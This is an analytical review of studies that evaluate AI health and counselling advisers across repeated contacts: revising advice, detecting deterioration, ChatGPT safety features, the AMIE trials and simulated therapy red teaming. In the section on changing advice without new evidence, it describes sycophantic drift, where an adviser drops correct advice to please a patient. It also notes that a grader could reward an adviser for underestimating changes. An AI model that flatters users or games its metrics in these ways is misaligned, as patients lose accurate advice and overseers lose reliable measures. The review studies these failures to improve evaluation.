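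Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint, meaning they settle on a level at the start and give too little weight to what follows. They found that deleting the opening lowered agreement for most models at the early checkpoints, while deleting later turns made little difference. But if the opening fixed the final answer, deleting it should also lower agreement at the last checkpoint. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, it did so by only about 0.02, which could easily be chance. The models may have worked out the complaint from later turns, which often reveal it. They also never saw their own earlier answers, so they can't have been defending them. The study gives good evidence that more facts failed to improve the models' judgement, but weaker evidence that anchoring is the reason.

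Munnangi and Savage tested five models on patients' questions from Reddit and kept each model's earlier replies in the conversation. All five models' scores fell as the conversation went on. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the patient's opening question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3 over the same three questions.

Mistakes also tended to cluster. After a wrong answer, the next answer was wrong 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 22% after a fully correct answer. Models may build on their own errors instead of revising them. Some conversations could also be harder than others, which would make errors cluster even if each answer had no effect on the next.

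To distinguish between these explanations, Munnangi and Savage replaced each model's earlier replies with the doctors' replies. If the models' own mistakes had misled them, scores should have risen. On the third question, GPT-5's score fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's change could have been due to chance. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from harder follow-up questions. The doctors' replies were also much shorter than the models', so the models may have had less to work from.

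The average score covers all of a patient's later messages, whether the patient gives a new fact, asks for an explanation or just says thank you, so a falling score in these conversations doesn't measure failure to revise. Munnangi and Savage suggest using their data to check more specifically whether a model changes its reasoning when a patient mentions, several messages in, that she is pregnant. They also note that the data don't cover a patient who returns days later with a new symptom.

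### Changing advice without new evidence

A grader who looked only for missed updates would encourage advisers to change their advice without good reason. Suppose the adviser tells the patient on day 16 not to take ibuprofen without checking first, and the patient replies, "My neighbour takes both and she's fine." The adviser has learned nothing new about the patient's kidneys. If it now writes that a few tablets won't hurt, it has changed its advice to please the patient, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

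*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which new evidence changes a belief, from sycophantic drift, in which influence within the conversation changes it without new evidence. The two can look identical in a transcript that shows only the old and new positions, so a grader also needs to see what happened in between.

The benchmark contains 2,400 invented histories of a user talking to a model over 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. Between sessions, the user's beliefs may stay the same, change in response to evidence, or contradict what the user said before. Other sessions contain no new evidence but give the model an opportunity to nudge the user towards a different view. After each session, the model estimates the user's current beliefs on scales from −1 to +1.

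The most useful of their measures for an adviser is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

index = share of evidence sessions with an update − share of no-evidence sessions with an update

An update is any change in the model's estimate above a set size. A model that updates in 80% of sessions with new evidence and 20% of those without scores 0.6. A model that always updates or never updates scores 0. The index doesn't measure the direction of a change, so a model that moves its estimate the wrong way after new evidence still gets credit.

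When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B 0.19. Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off. GPT-4o tracked genuine changes best but resisted drift poorly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite. I would not put much weight on the drift result.

The printed formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's true belief. If the user's belief hasn't changed, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect drift score, however far its estimate moved. The reported scores run from 0.57 to 0.81, so either the users' beliefs moved in those sessions or the calculation differed from the formula.

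All seven models date from 2024, and the benchmark measures how well they track a user's beliefs, not how they handle their own advice. To track beliefs, a model only has to record that the patient now thinks ibuprofen is safe, while an adviser should also still disagree. The results therefore can't show how often today's advisers give way to a patient who pushes back, though the same distinction and subtraction would work for measuring that.

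### Scoring both kinds of error

On day 16, the adviser suggested paracetamol and told the patient to check before taking ibuprofen. The table applies the distinction to the patient's next message.

| | Advice changes | Advice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact changed | Revision: the patient has taken ibuprofen for two days and has hardly passed urine since, and the adviser tells them to get medical help that day | Missed update: the adviser gets the same news and again suggests paracetamol |
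| No relevant fact changed | Drift: the patient says a neighbour takes both drugs, and the adviser says a few tablets will be fine | Consistency: the adviser hears about the neighbour and explains again why the patient should check first |

A grader has to score both rows, because an adviser can get a perfect score on one by ignoring the other. Qwen3-32B came close to this in WARD. It had no stopping regressions in 42 opportunities, the best result of any model, but it looked stable largely because it seldom responded to change. When the right decision changed, it gave the new one only 20.51% of the time.

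A single combined percentage can hide an adviser's failure to revise its advice when the facts change. Suppose a test contains 20 pairs of checkpoints, each starting from correct advice, and a relevant fact changes in only two of them. An adviser that never changes its advice is right in 18 pairs and scores 90%. Separate figures would show that it got all 18 stable pairs right and missed both changes. In many professional relationships, facts change rarely but the changes matter a great deal, so the combined figure would be most misleading about the cases where mistakes could be most harmful.

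Such a test could send the adviser several versions of the next message: one with a new fact, one with only pressure, and one with neither. The adviser's earlier reply has to stay in the conversation. WARD and the triage study leave earlier answers out, which isolates the model's judgement of the facts but rules out this kind of drift, since the model has no previous advice to abandon.

Using the table also requires someone to write a reference answer for each version, because a fact is relevant only if it changes the right advice. A normal blood test result should end the reminders about the test, but it doesn't make ibuprofen safe to take freely with ramipril. Some changes, such as a patient slowly getting worse between contacts, have no obvious date.

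Preferences count as facts too. If a patient says they would rather put up with a sore knee than take more tablets, the adviser should change its plan, even though the medical evidence is the same. The adviser would be drifting only if it also changed what it said about the risks.

An adviser may also change its advice when the facts haven't changed, because the earlier advice was wrong. If it forgot the blood test on day 0 and raises it on day 16, a grader that penalized every change made without new facts would teach it to stand by its mistakes. Grading each reply against the reference answer for its checkpoint avoids this, because the day 0 reply loses marks for omitting the test and the day 16 reply gains marks for correcting the omission. The day 16 reply should also say plainly that the earlier advice left out the test, since a patient given conflicting advice without explanation may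 reasonably keep following the first version.

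## Watching for deterioration between contacts

A grader can put a checkpoint just after a laboratory result arrives, but depression that deepens over a winter has no such date. The adviser can notice it only by comparing the client's current state with their earlier one, and an adviser that assesses each session fairly well may still be bad at this.

### Every comparison has two errors

Suppose an adviser estimates a client's depression after each session, on a scale where a higher score is worse. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points. To find out whether the client has got worse, the adviser subtracts the previous estimate from the new one, so the difference contains both errors. If the errors are independent, the SD of the error in the change is:

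√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

If the adviser raises an alarm whenever the estimated score has risen by at least 3 points, it will raise a false alarm in about 14% of comparisons where the client hasn't changed. It will also miss half of the clients who have got worse by exactly 3 points, because their estimated change is as likely to fall below 3 as above it. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

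| Alarm at an estimated rise of | False alarms when nothing has changed | True 3-point rises caught | True 5-point rises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 24% | 64% | 86% |
| 3 points | 14% | 50% | 76% |
| 5 points | 4% | 24% | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the adviser needs errors that are smaller or more alike from one session to the next. If it always scores a reserved client 3 points too low, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the change is right. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors in the two sessions, the SD of the change falls to 1.4 points, and fewer than 2% of unchanged clients set off an alarm at 3 points. The session scores are no more accurate than before, so a grader who checks only those scores can't tell which of two advisers is better at noticing a decline.

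### Five sessions with the same client

*LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this difference. It contains 7,749 trajectories, each with five counselling sessions with the same simulated client. The scale is the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about how often a person has had each of eight symptoms, such as low mood or poor sleep, in the past two weeks. Each symptom scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 24. A total of 10 is the usual cutoff for at least moderate depression, and doctors regard a change of 5 points as clinically meaningful.

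Real counselling transcripts with a depression score for every session are rarely public. Li and colleagues therefore set the client's score before each session and had a language model play a client with symptoms to match. They took the client profiles from real counselling cases and the score sequences from a study that measured people every three months for a year. A method under test reads the transcripts and estimates the PHQ-8 total for each session without seeing the true scores from earlier sessions.

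Li and colleagues tested nine versions of five existing methods. Some have a language model fill in the questionnaire from the transcript, and others train a smaller model to predict the score. They used seven measures besides the average error per session. These are the results on one of the three sets of dialogues.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in the change between sessions | 2.71–3.47 points, against 2.48 for always predicting no change |
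| Direction of changes of 5 points or more | Right for 64–83% |
| Crossings of the cutoff | Caught 11–30% of upward and 9–33% of downward crossings |
| Type of course: improving, worsening, fluctuating or stable | Average F1 of 0.26–0.51 |
| Session error for each type of course | Higher for worsening clients, partly because they were more depressed |
| Average error in the change in each symptom | 0.46–0.51 points, against 0.31 for always predicting no change |
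| Direction of symptom changes | Right for 37–73% |

Only three of the nine versions estimate separate symptoms, so the last two rows cover those three.

Losing to a rule that always predicts no change is a less serious failing than it sounds. Clients' scores moved by only 2.48 points on average from one session to the next, so the rule is seldom far off, but it would never warn anyone. The methods usually got the direction of a large change right, but an estimated rise of 0.1 points counts as the right direction for a true rise of 7, and an estimate that small would not trigger any sensible alarm.

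The figures for crossings matter more for an alarm, and the best version caught only 30% of clients who crossed into probable depression. To catch a crossing, a method has to place the sessions before and after it on the correct sides of the cutoff. Most of these sessions were close to the cutoff, and the methods placed each one correctly only 53% to 64% of the time. If the two placements were independent, a method that was right 60% of the time would get both right 36% of the time.

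The version with the most accurate session scores had an average error of 2.59 points per session and 3.06 points for changes. If its session errors had been independent, the error for changes would have been about 3.7 points, so the errors partly cancelled, but not enough to make changes easy to see. Li and colleagues also calculated that repeating each client's average score for all five sessions would give a session error of 1.70 points, lower than any real method's, but would never show a change. Most of the variation in scores is between clients, so a method can do well on sessions by identifying which clients tend to be depressed.

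The measures of direction and crossings cover only the occasions when the client really changed, so they don't count false alarms. The nearest substitute is how often a method recognised a stable course. The version that was best at sorting courses into types recognised 63% of the stable ones. It mislabelled the rest, some of them as "improving", which would not raise a false alarm.

When Li and colleagues let two of the methods read the earlier sessions as well, the average error in the change fell from 3.22 to 2.83 points for one and from 3.08 to 2.71 for the other, because they estimated smaller changes. The correlation between estimated and true changes got worse, falling from 0.31 to 0.23 for the first method and from 0.39 to 0.30 for the second. The share of upward crossings that the second method caught also fell by half, from 22% to 11%.

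Estimated improvements shrank even more than estimated declines. When clients improved by about seven points, the second method estimated an average improvement of 3.4 points without the earlier sessions and 1.2 with them. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms from earlier sessions keep the estimate high after the client has recovered. Training an adviser only to reduce the error in its estimates of change would reward it for underestimating changes, so a grader needs to report both that error and the share of real declines caught.

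All of these clients are invented. They reveal their symptoms through cues that the designers had tested beforehand, while a real client may hide a bad month or talk about something else. Each client's life story and scores come from different people. GPT-5.4 could tell short excerpts of the dialogues from real counselling 69% to 74% of the time, compared with 83% for two older synthetic collections, so the new dialogues are more realistic but still distinguishable from real ones. The prompts gave the order of the sessions but not the months between them, so the benchmark can't show whether a method allows for elapsed time. Real clients could be easier or harder to follow. The flattening also appeared in dialogues from a second language model, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one simulator.

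An adviser that is in touch with the client can simply ask them to fill in the questionnaire, rather than guess their score from a conversation about something else. The answers will still contain errors. England's national psychological therapy service measures depression at every session. Li and colleagues cite evidence that patients do better when clinicians receive repeated symptom scores, but that screening patients once makes no difference.

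### Signals from phones and watches

A client who sends no messages may still wear a watch and carry a phone. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use data from these devices to estimate people's ratings of their own wellbeing. It compared the models with a baseline that ignores the device data and always predicts the average score from the training data.

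| Data | People | Score to predict | Baseline error | Best model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone sensors | Students over 28 days | Daily mood | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Fitbit | 16 people over five months | Daily stress | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Phone and Fitbit | 497 students in ten-week periods | Weekly anxiety | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Wu and colleagues combined five language models with four ways of giving them the data, and ran each combination with and without an instruction to reason step by step. This produced 40 results for each of three datasets. Only 12 of the 120 results beat the baseline, and none of those was for anxiety.

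One model's errors grew as the record got longer when it received the whole record in its prompt. When a search program instead picked out only the past days most similar to the current one, a longer record reduced the errors by about 29% on the stress data and 9% on the anxiety data. An adviser therefore needs to be able to find the relevant parts of a long history as well as store it.

The models also had to explain their estimates. Several open models wrote fluent explanations that almost never identified a peak, trough or turning point in the data, according to an LLM judge. A client or nurse reading one might reasonably think the model had studied the trend.

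Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model in the study, was well behind the leading models by October 2026, so newer ones may do better. The study also measured how well the models estimated a score on a given day, not whether they noticed a change. As with LongCounsel-8, a baseline can do well on that measure without ever detecting a decline. Wu and colleagues used old data, so nobody received a warning and they could not test whether one would have helped.

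### What the product has to provide

To act on a client's decline between contacts, an AI adviser needs a product with a lasting record, a timer that runs the model when nobody has written, permission and a channel to contact the client, and a person who has agreed to receive its reports. Professional duties to monitor assume that the adviser has all of these. A grader can fairly expect more of an AI adviser as its product adds each one.

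| The product has | A grader can expect the adviser to |
|---|---|
| Only the current conversation | Judge how the client is now and explain what to watch for |
| A lasting record as well | Compare the client with last time, and return to open matters when they next write |
| A clock as well | Notice that a check is overdue or that the client has gone quiet |
| Permission and a channel as well | Write first and ask how the client is |
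| A person to receive concerns as well | Pass on a decline that the client can't or won't act on |

If an adviser stays silent while a client gets worse, the grader should first find out how far down this table the product goes.

Lin and colleagues, mostly biomedical informatics researchers at Columbia University, drew on about 40 earlier studies to propose checks for health agents that work over many sessions. They propose judging follow-up by whether the agent returns to unresolved matters unprompted, and accountability by whether it takes account of partial gains and setbacks or starts afresh each time.

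Suppose a client scores 18 on the PHQ-8 in March, 11 in June and 14 in September. An adviser with no record would treat 14 as a first score. One that remembered only June might announce a relapse, though measurement error alone could produce a 3-point rise. Only an adviser that had all three scores would pass the accountability check. It could tell the client that they had kept part of their improvement, and arrange to ask again in a few weeks in case the rise continued.

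Two more of Lin and colleagues' checks also cover the opposite mistake, doing too much. An agent should respond to meaningful changes without overreacting to passing ones, and should make timely contact without excessive intervention. For a patient who has just left hospital after heart failure, they suggest frequent check-ins at first, then fewer once the patient is stable, while the agent continues to flag important changes. They do not define "timely" or "excessive" in numbers, so a grader would have to add dates and thresholds for each condition. They also have not tried the checks on a product.

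For now, patients often do the monitoring themselves. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of their use of chatbots such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi. Of the 587 entries that recorded a consultation, 558 involved a chatbot and 109 a clinician, including 80 that involved both. A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy asked a chatbot about her recovery every day and used the answers to judge which symptoms needed urgent care. A patient with kidney stones said she treated chatbots as her health assistant because doctors don't constantly track a patient's condition.

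In these cases the patient decided when to check in. That works only while the patient is well enough to ask and suspects that something may be wrong, and people with worsening depression may lose the motivation to ask. Some patients also had to keep track of earlier conversations. One complained that her chatbot couldn't remember what she had asked the day before and that its advice often contradicted its previous answer.

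A chatbot told another patient, who had an ovarian cyst, that harmless changes last a day or two and worrying ones last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She used this rule to decide her own symptoms were harmless. Cao and colleagues deliberately did not correct the chatbots' answers, and a diary can't show whether she was right.

The diaries are better evidence of how patients use chatbots than of how often they use them. The researchers paid $1.50 for each valid entry but nothing for days without a consultation, and they left out ten people whose entries were too brief or off topic. Most of the 25 participants were women in their twenties.

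### What OpenAI has changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its own rules after many more messages. A test that graded only the reply to the first mention would miss the later failure. OpenAI was also researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another.

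Two months later, OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Grading such replies is difficult even for experts. Clinicians who rated whether replies to sensitive messages were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

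In May 2026, OpenAI announced two features that partly provide the record and the route to another person. One carries information between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, when an earlier conversation contained signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time, separate from its general memory of the user, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

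OpenAI tested the new safeguards on invented high-risk cases. For suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The company did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual mistake in a summary can affect later conversations, and the user may not know why ChatGPT has become more cautious.

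The other feature, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult user nominate one other adult for ChatGPT to notify. The nominee has a week to accept. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that seems seriously worrying, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message explaining that self-harm came up and asking them to check in, with no details of the chat.

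These features are meant for emergencies, so they would probably not respond to a client whose PHQ-8 score rose from 6 to 12 over several months. They are also triggered by something the user does. According to OpenAI's help pages, a message headed "Just checking in" appears when the system detects signs of distress in what the user types or, in OpenAI's own browser, reads. It would not reach someone who was in distress last week and has since stopped using the product. A grader could test whether ChatGPT uses an earlier warning sign when the person returns, but these features give no grounds for marking it down when the person stays away.

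### When an adviser watches too closely

An adviser that checks often will raise many false alarms. The adviser from the start of this section has an error SD of 2 points and an alarm threshold of 3. If it scores a client weekly for a year and compares each score with the one before, it will raise about seven false alarms, on average, for a client who never gets worse.

The adviser could check again before acting. If it makes a second new estimate with an independent error and acts only when both new estimates are at least 3 points above the old one, false alarms fall from 14% to between 5% and 6% of comparisons. But it then catches only a third of true 3-point rises, compared with half for a single check.

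False alarms are even harder to avoid when the danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about 12% of its alerts would be right. OpenAI says its own system has to tolerate some false positives for the same reason, to find a useful share of the people at risk. This is a good reason to have a person review each case before anyone contacts a friend or relative.

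The harm from a false alarm depends on what the adviser does next. Asking a client how they have been sleeping does little harm. Messaging their sister over a false alarm could embarrass the client and lead them to say less next time. An adviser can therefore use a low threshold for asking a question and a much higher one for involving another person. A grader should penalise a false alarm according to the action that followed it.

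A warning can be unpleasant and still be right. One patient in the study by Cao and colleagues wrote that a chatbot had made her ear problem sound very serious by telling her that an infection could affect the nerves in her head. She also wrote that the warning made her go straight to hospital, and she turned out to have a perforated eardrum. A grader who considered only her anxiety would have marked down advice that got her examined.

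Monitoring can also reassure people who should be worried, a danger Wu and colleagues mention alongside needless anxiety. If an adviser misses most declines, a client may wrongly take its silence to mean that nothing has changed. The adviser should therefore tell the client at the start what it can detect and when to seek help without waiting to hear from it.

Frequent contact can do subtler harm to clients who were managing well. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent that constantly directs people may undermine their confidence, and training could make an adviser encourage people to depend on it. They suggest that graders repeatedly ask users how competent and independent they feel, because how often people reply to check-ins doesn't show whether they still need them.

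Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because an adviser can't tell how a client has changed since last month without a record of last month, and phone data can reveal where a person goes and when they sleep. OpenAI limits what it keeps and passes on, and its August 2025 statement said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Lin and colleagues want agents to seek consent repeatedly, let people delete what they have shared, and state clearly when, why and on whose authority they act.

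Deletion also changes what a grader can expect. If a client deletes the sessions from a bad month, the adviser should not lose marks for failing to notice that the client is getting worse again. But it should tell the client it no longer has anything from that month to compare with. The grader can mark down a reply such as "you seem about the same as last time", because the adviser has no record to support it.

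## Grading a course of simulated visits

Most of the tests described so far give the model a history made mostly by others. Testing how an adviser handles the results of its own advice requires someone to play the client, follow or ignore that advice, and come back for another visit.

Medical schools already use a one-visit version called the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). A student interviews an actor playing a patient, and examiners mark the student on a standard form. In March 2025, researchers at Google extended the format to three visits.

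### Three visits with the same actor

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 primary care physicians with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a medical research system. The study used 100 scenarios, 20 in each of five specialties, and each scenario had three visits. An actor played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order, for a total of 600 conversations. Each patient had the same physician for all three visits. Neither the actors nor the specialists who graded the visits knew which conversations were AMIE's.

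The scenario writers set out the patient's symptoms and history at the first visit. For each later visit, they specified how the symptoms had changed, how the patient had responded to treatment, and what any tests had found. Some patients withheld information or had two conditions whose treatments conflicted. Each visit had a reference plan consistent with British clinical guidelines. Both AMIE and the physicians could consult a library of 627 guideline documents.

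One part of AMIE talks to the patient and replies within seconds. The other takes up to a minute to write a management plan by picking out relevant guidelines, drafting four plans and merging them. Between visits, AMIE keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. It is instructed to note in the summary how the patient's condition has progressed. AMIE therefore has the means for what Haggerty and colleagues call management continuity, as well as informational continuity. In the ramipril case, a plan written on day 0 could still list the blood test on day 16.

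After each visit, AMIE and the physicians wrote down their diagnoses, the tests and treatments they recommended, and their arrangements for follow-up. Specialists graded these answers along with the transcripts. One of their forms covered ten features of good management, which Palepu and colleagues adapted from earlier research on how doctors manage patients:

- choosing among several defensible options
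- weighing preferences, constraints and values
- making decisions together with the patient
- monitoring and adjusting the plan
- handling competing priorities
- knowing the illness and its treatments
- teaching and motivating the patient
- building a relationship
- predicting what will happen
- organising the visit

Each feature gets a rating from "very poor" to "excellent". The monitoring item covers how well the doctor monitored and adjusted the management plan over time. It sets no deadline and lists no required actions, so two specialists could both rate a doctor "good" for different reasons. A separate question covers whether the doctor remembered important information from earlier visits.

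### Results at each visit

The table gives the share of scenarios in which specialists approved of AMIE's work, followed by the physicians' share.

| What the specialists judged | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan was appropriate overall | 88% and 74% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The treatments were appropriate | No significant difference | 85% and 71% | No significant difference |
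| The treatments fitted a guideline | 89% and 75% | 91% and 76% | 93% and 81% |
| The treatments were precise enough | 94% and 67% | 90% and 70% | 91% and 70% |
| The tests were precise enough | 91% and 91% | 99% and 84% | 100% and 88% |

At the first visit, AMIE's plans were more often appropriate than the physicians', but its requests for tests were no more precise. Over the next two visits, the difference in appropriateness stopped being significant and a difference in precision appeared. This is some evidence that performance at a first visit imperfectly predicts performance at later ones. The evidence would be stronger if Palepu and colleagues had tested whether the size of each difference changed between visits, because a difference can lose statistical significance without shrinking much.

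They also describe AMIE's plans as "non-inferior" to the physicians'. That term usually means that researchers chose a margin in advance and showed that the new treatment was not worse by more than that. Their statistical methods test for differences and include no such margin. It's safer to say that the physicians did not do significantly better on any of the 15 measures of plan quality, although they scored slightly higher on some, such as avoiding inappropriate tests at the later visits.

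One result about follow-up needs correcting. At the first visit, specialists approved the follow-up recommendations in 100% of AMIE's scenarios and 98% of the physicians', and Palepu and colleagues report p < 0.001. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the scenarios where the two sides got different verdicts. With 100 scenarios, there can be only two of these, both in AMIE's favour. If neither side were better, two such scenarios would both favour the same side half of the time:

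p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

So the result gives no good reason to think that AMIE was better at recommending follow-up. A referee questioned the same figure, according to the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), the version that *Nature* published. The researchers replied that they had resolved one inconsistency in their statistics. They also had three specialists grade each case instead of one.

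Even with the right p-value, the question could not separate the two sides because it was so easy that almost everyone passed. Graders had to decide whether the plan contained suitable follow-up, which they can do from a single reply.

The ten-feature form was more informative. For each visit, Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with the physicians on all ten features using the specialists' ratings, and on seven of them using the actors' ratings. Across these 51 comparisons, the two tied in a median of 50% of scenarios. AMIE was rated higher in a median of 42% and the physician in a median of 8%.

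On monitoring and adjusting the plan, ties became less common with each visit, and AMIE and the physicians each won more comparisons. This is probably because there is hardly anything to monitor or adjust at a first visit, so raters had little basis for preferring either side. Some of the early ties may even be cases where a rater marked the item as not applicable, since the count combines the two. By the third visit, raters had seen how each side responded to two sets of new facts. Using this item on first visits alone would therefore mostly fail to distinguish between advisers.

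The comparison is less certain to hold for doctors in general. One referee who read two of the cases thought the physician in the rheumatoid arthritis case jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions. The physicians worked in India and Canada, but specialists graded them against British guidelines.

The referees also asked how much of AMIE's performance came from its design. The researchers reran the study with simulated patients and automated grading, using 12 versions of the system. A referee pointed out that a newer Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did substantially better on its own than the full AMIE system built on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. A stored summary and plan may therefore matter less as the underlying models improve, at least when there are only three visits and the model can reread the transcripts.

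### Why the patient always came back

Every patient in this study returned because the protocol scheduled the visit, so AMIE never had to choose a date, notice that one had passed, or contact someone who had not turned up. If the researchers had used the ramipril case, they could have scheduled the three visits for days 0, 16 and 30, and the simulation would have skipped day 14.

AMIE also had help in returning to open matters. For visits after the first, its software gave the model separate instructions to refer to earlier visits, discuss any results that had arrived since, and ask what had changed. These instructions are sensible in a product, but they give away part of the answer in a test of follow-up, where the adviser should have to work out for itself that something is outstanding.

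Weeks or months passed between visits in the scenarios, but the real gap was about two days. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the physicians, who had less time to forget. A longer gap might have favoured AMIE, because its stored summary does not degrade over time. But doctors write notes to avoid relying on memory, and one of the referees asked whether the physicians in the study could take notes.

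The scenarios also fixed the patient's course in advance. A doctor who forgot to order a test on the first visit could still receive its result at the second. If the scenario specified that a drug had worked, the patient would report improvement whether or not the doctor had explained how to take it. This design gives AMIE and the physician the same second and third visits, so a difference in their scores can't come from one of them having an easier patient. But it also means that earlier advice has little effect on what happens later, and that doctors get no credit for preventing problems.

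Finally, the specialists graded each visit separately but saw all three at once, and someone who knows that the third visit reveals a serious illness may judge the first more harshly. WARD, the hospital benchmark, avoids this by withholding later facts from its reference answers as well as from the models. Hindsight probably doesn't explain the pattern in the monitoring ratings, though, because the actors filled in their forms after each visit and their ratings showed the same decline in ties.

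### One conversation in a real clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They recruited 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston, and each had one text chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk, but no chat met the criteria for stopping.

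Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers read each patient's chart to find the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three entries in 75%. The clinicians had access to the list before they saw the patient, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses the researchers used to grade it.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. Evaluators who did not know who wrote each plan found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in appropriateness or safety. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

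AMIE took part only at the start of the eight weeks, so the study doesn't examine follow-up. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans to see whether they worked. AMIE did not learn the test results, ask whether the patient had recovered, or get a chance to revise its list. The clinic also excluded patients with mental health complaints, for whom contact over several weeks often matters most. The study does give useful evidence that AMIE can interview real patients under supervision.

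### Four weeks of simulated therapy

Testing therapy on simulated clients avoids exposing real ones to a bad therapist. *TheraMind* and *PsychEval* simulate counselling over several sessions. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, also simulate the week between sessions. They call their method automated clinical red teaming. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a system can cause harm.

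The simulated patients all have alcohol use disorder. The researchers combined five types of patient from a national survey with three levels of readiness to change to make 15 characters, all played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each character has ten ratings from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness, craving and confidence that they can abstain. The therapist sees only what the patient writes.

When the therapist sends a message, the patient model works through five steps:

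1. It interprets the message in the light of the patient's beliefs and the conversation so far.
2. It updates the ten ratings.
3. It writes down why they changed, for example because the therapist ignored the patient's struggle.
4. It chooses a way of coping, such as changing the subject or hiding a feeling.
5. It writes the reply.

After the session, a model writes a journal of the patient's next week and updates the ratings again. It also checks for bad outcomes from a list that includes relapse, worse relationships, dropping out of therapy and suicide, and rates how much the patient blames the therapist. The next session starts from the patient's condition at the end of that week. Unlike AMIE's patients, these patients can get better or worse because of what the adviser said.

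Steenstra and colleagues tested six "therapists" on simulated patients. Two were ChatGPT with almost no instructions and a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. Two more were ChatGPT and Gemini with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing (MI), an established way of helping people find their own reasons to change. The fifth was a deliberately cruel AI, and the sixth was a government booklet about drinking, which the patients read in instalments. Each was due to see 30 patients for four weekly sessions, or 720 sessions in all, but only 369 took place because patients dropped out or died by suicide.

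All 30 of the cruel AI's patients left after one session, so the method can at least detect terrible therapy. But the cruel AI also had fewer recorded crises involving self-harm than the other AI therapists, so a grader who counted only those crises would have rated it the safest. Steenstra and colleagues think it had fewer because its patients left before they could express that much distress.

The other five produced these totals over the whole course.

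| Therapist | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Episodes of severe psychological decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, few instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, MI instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, MI instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The ranking depends on which outcome is compared. ChatGPT with few instructions had the fewest adverse outcomes, significantly fewer than the same model with MI instructions. But three of its patients died, compared with one for each of the therapists with MI instructions. With groups of 30, that difference could easily be due to chance, though it would still be worth taking seriously in a real service.

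The totals are also hard to compare because patients who stay longer have more time for something to go wrong. A therapist who keeps a struggling patient for four weeks may have more adverse outcomes than one who drives the patient away after one week. Reporting adverse outcomes per week in therapy, along with dropouts, would be fairer. Dropout also complicates the progress scores. Patients of Gemini with MI instructions and of ChatGPT with few instructions improved significantly from session to session, but the later scores come only from patients who were still attending.

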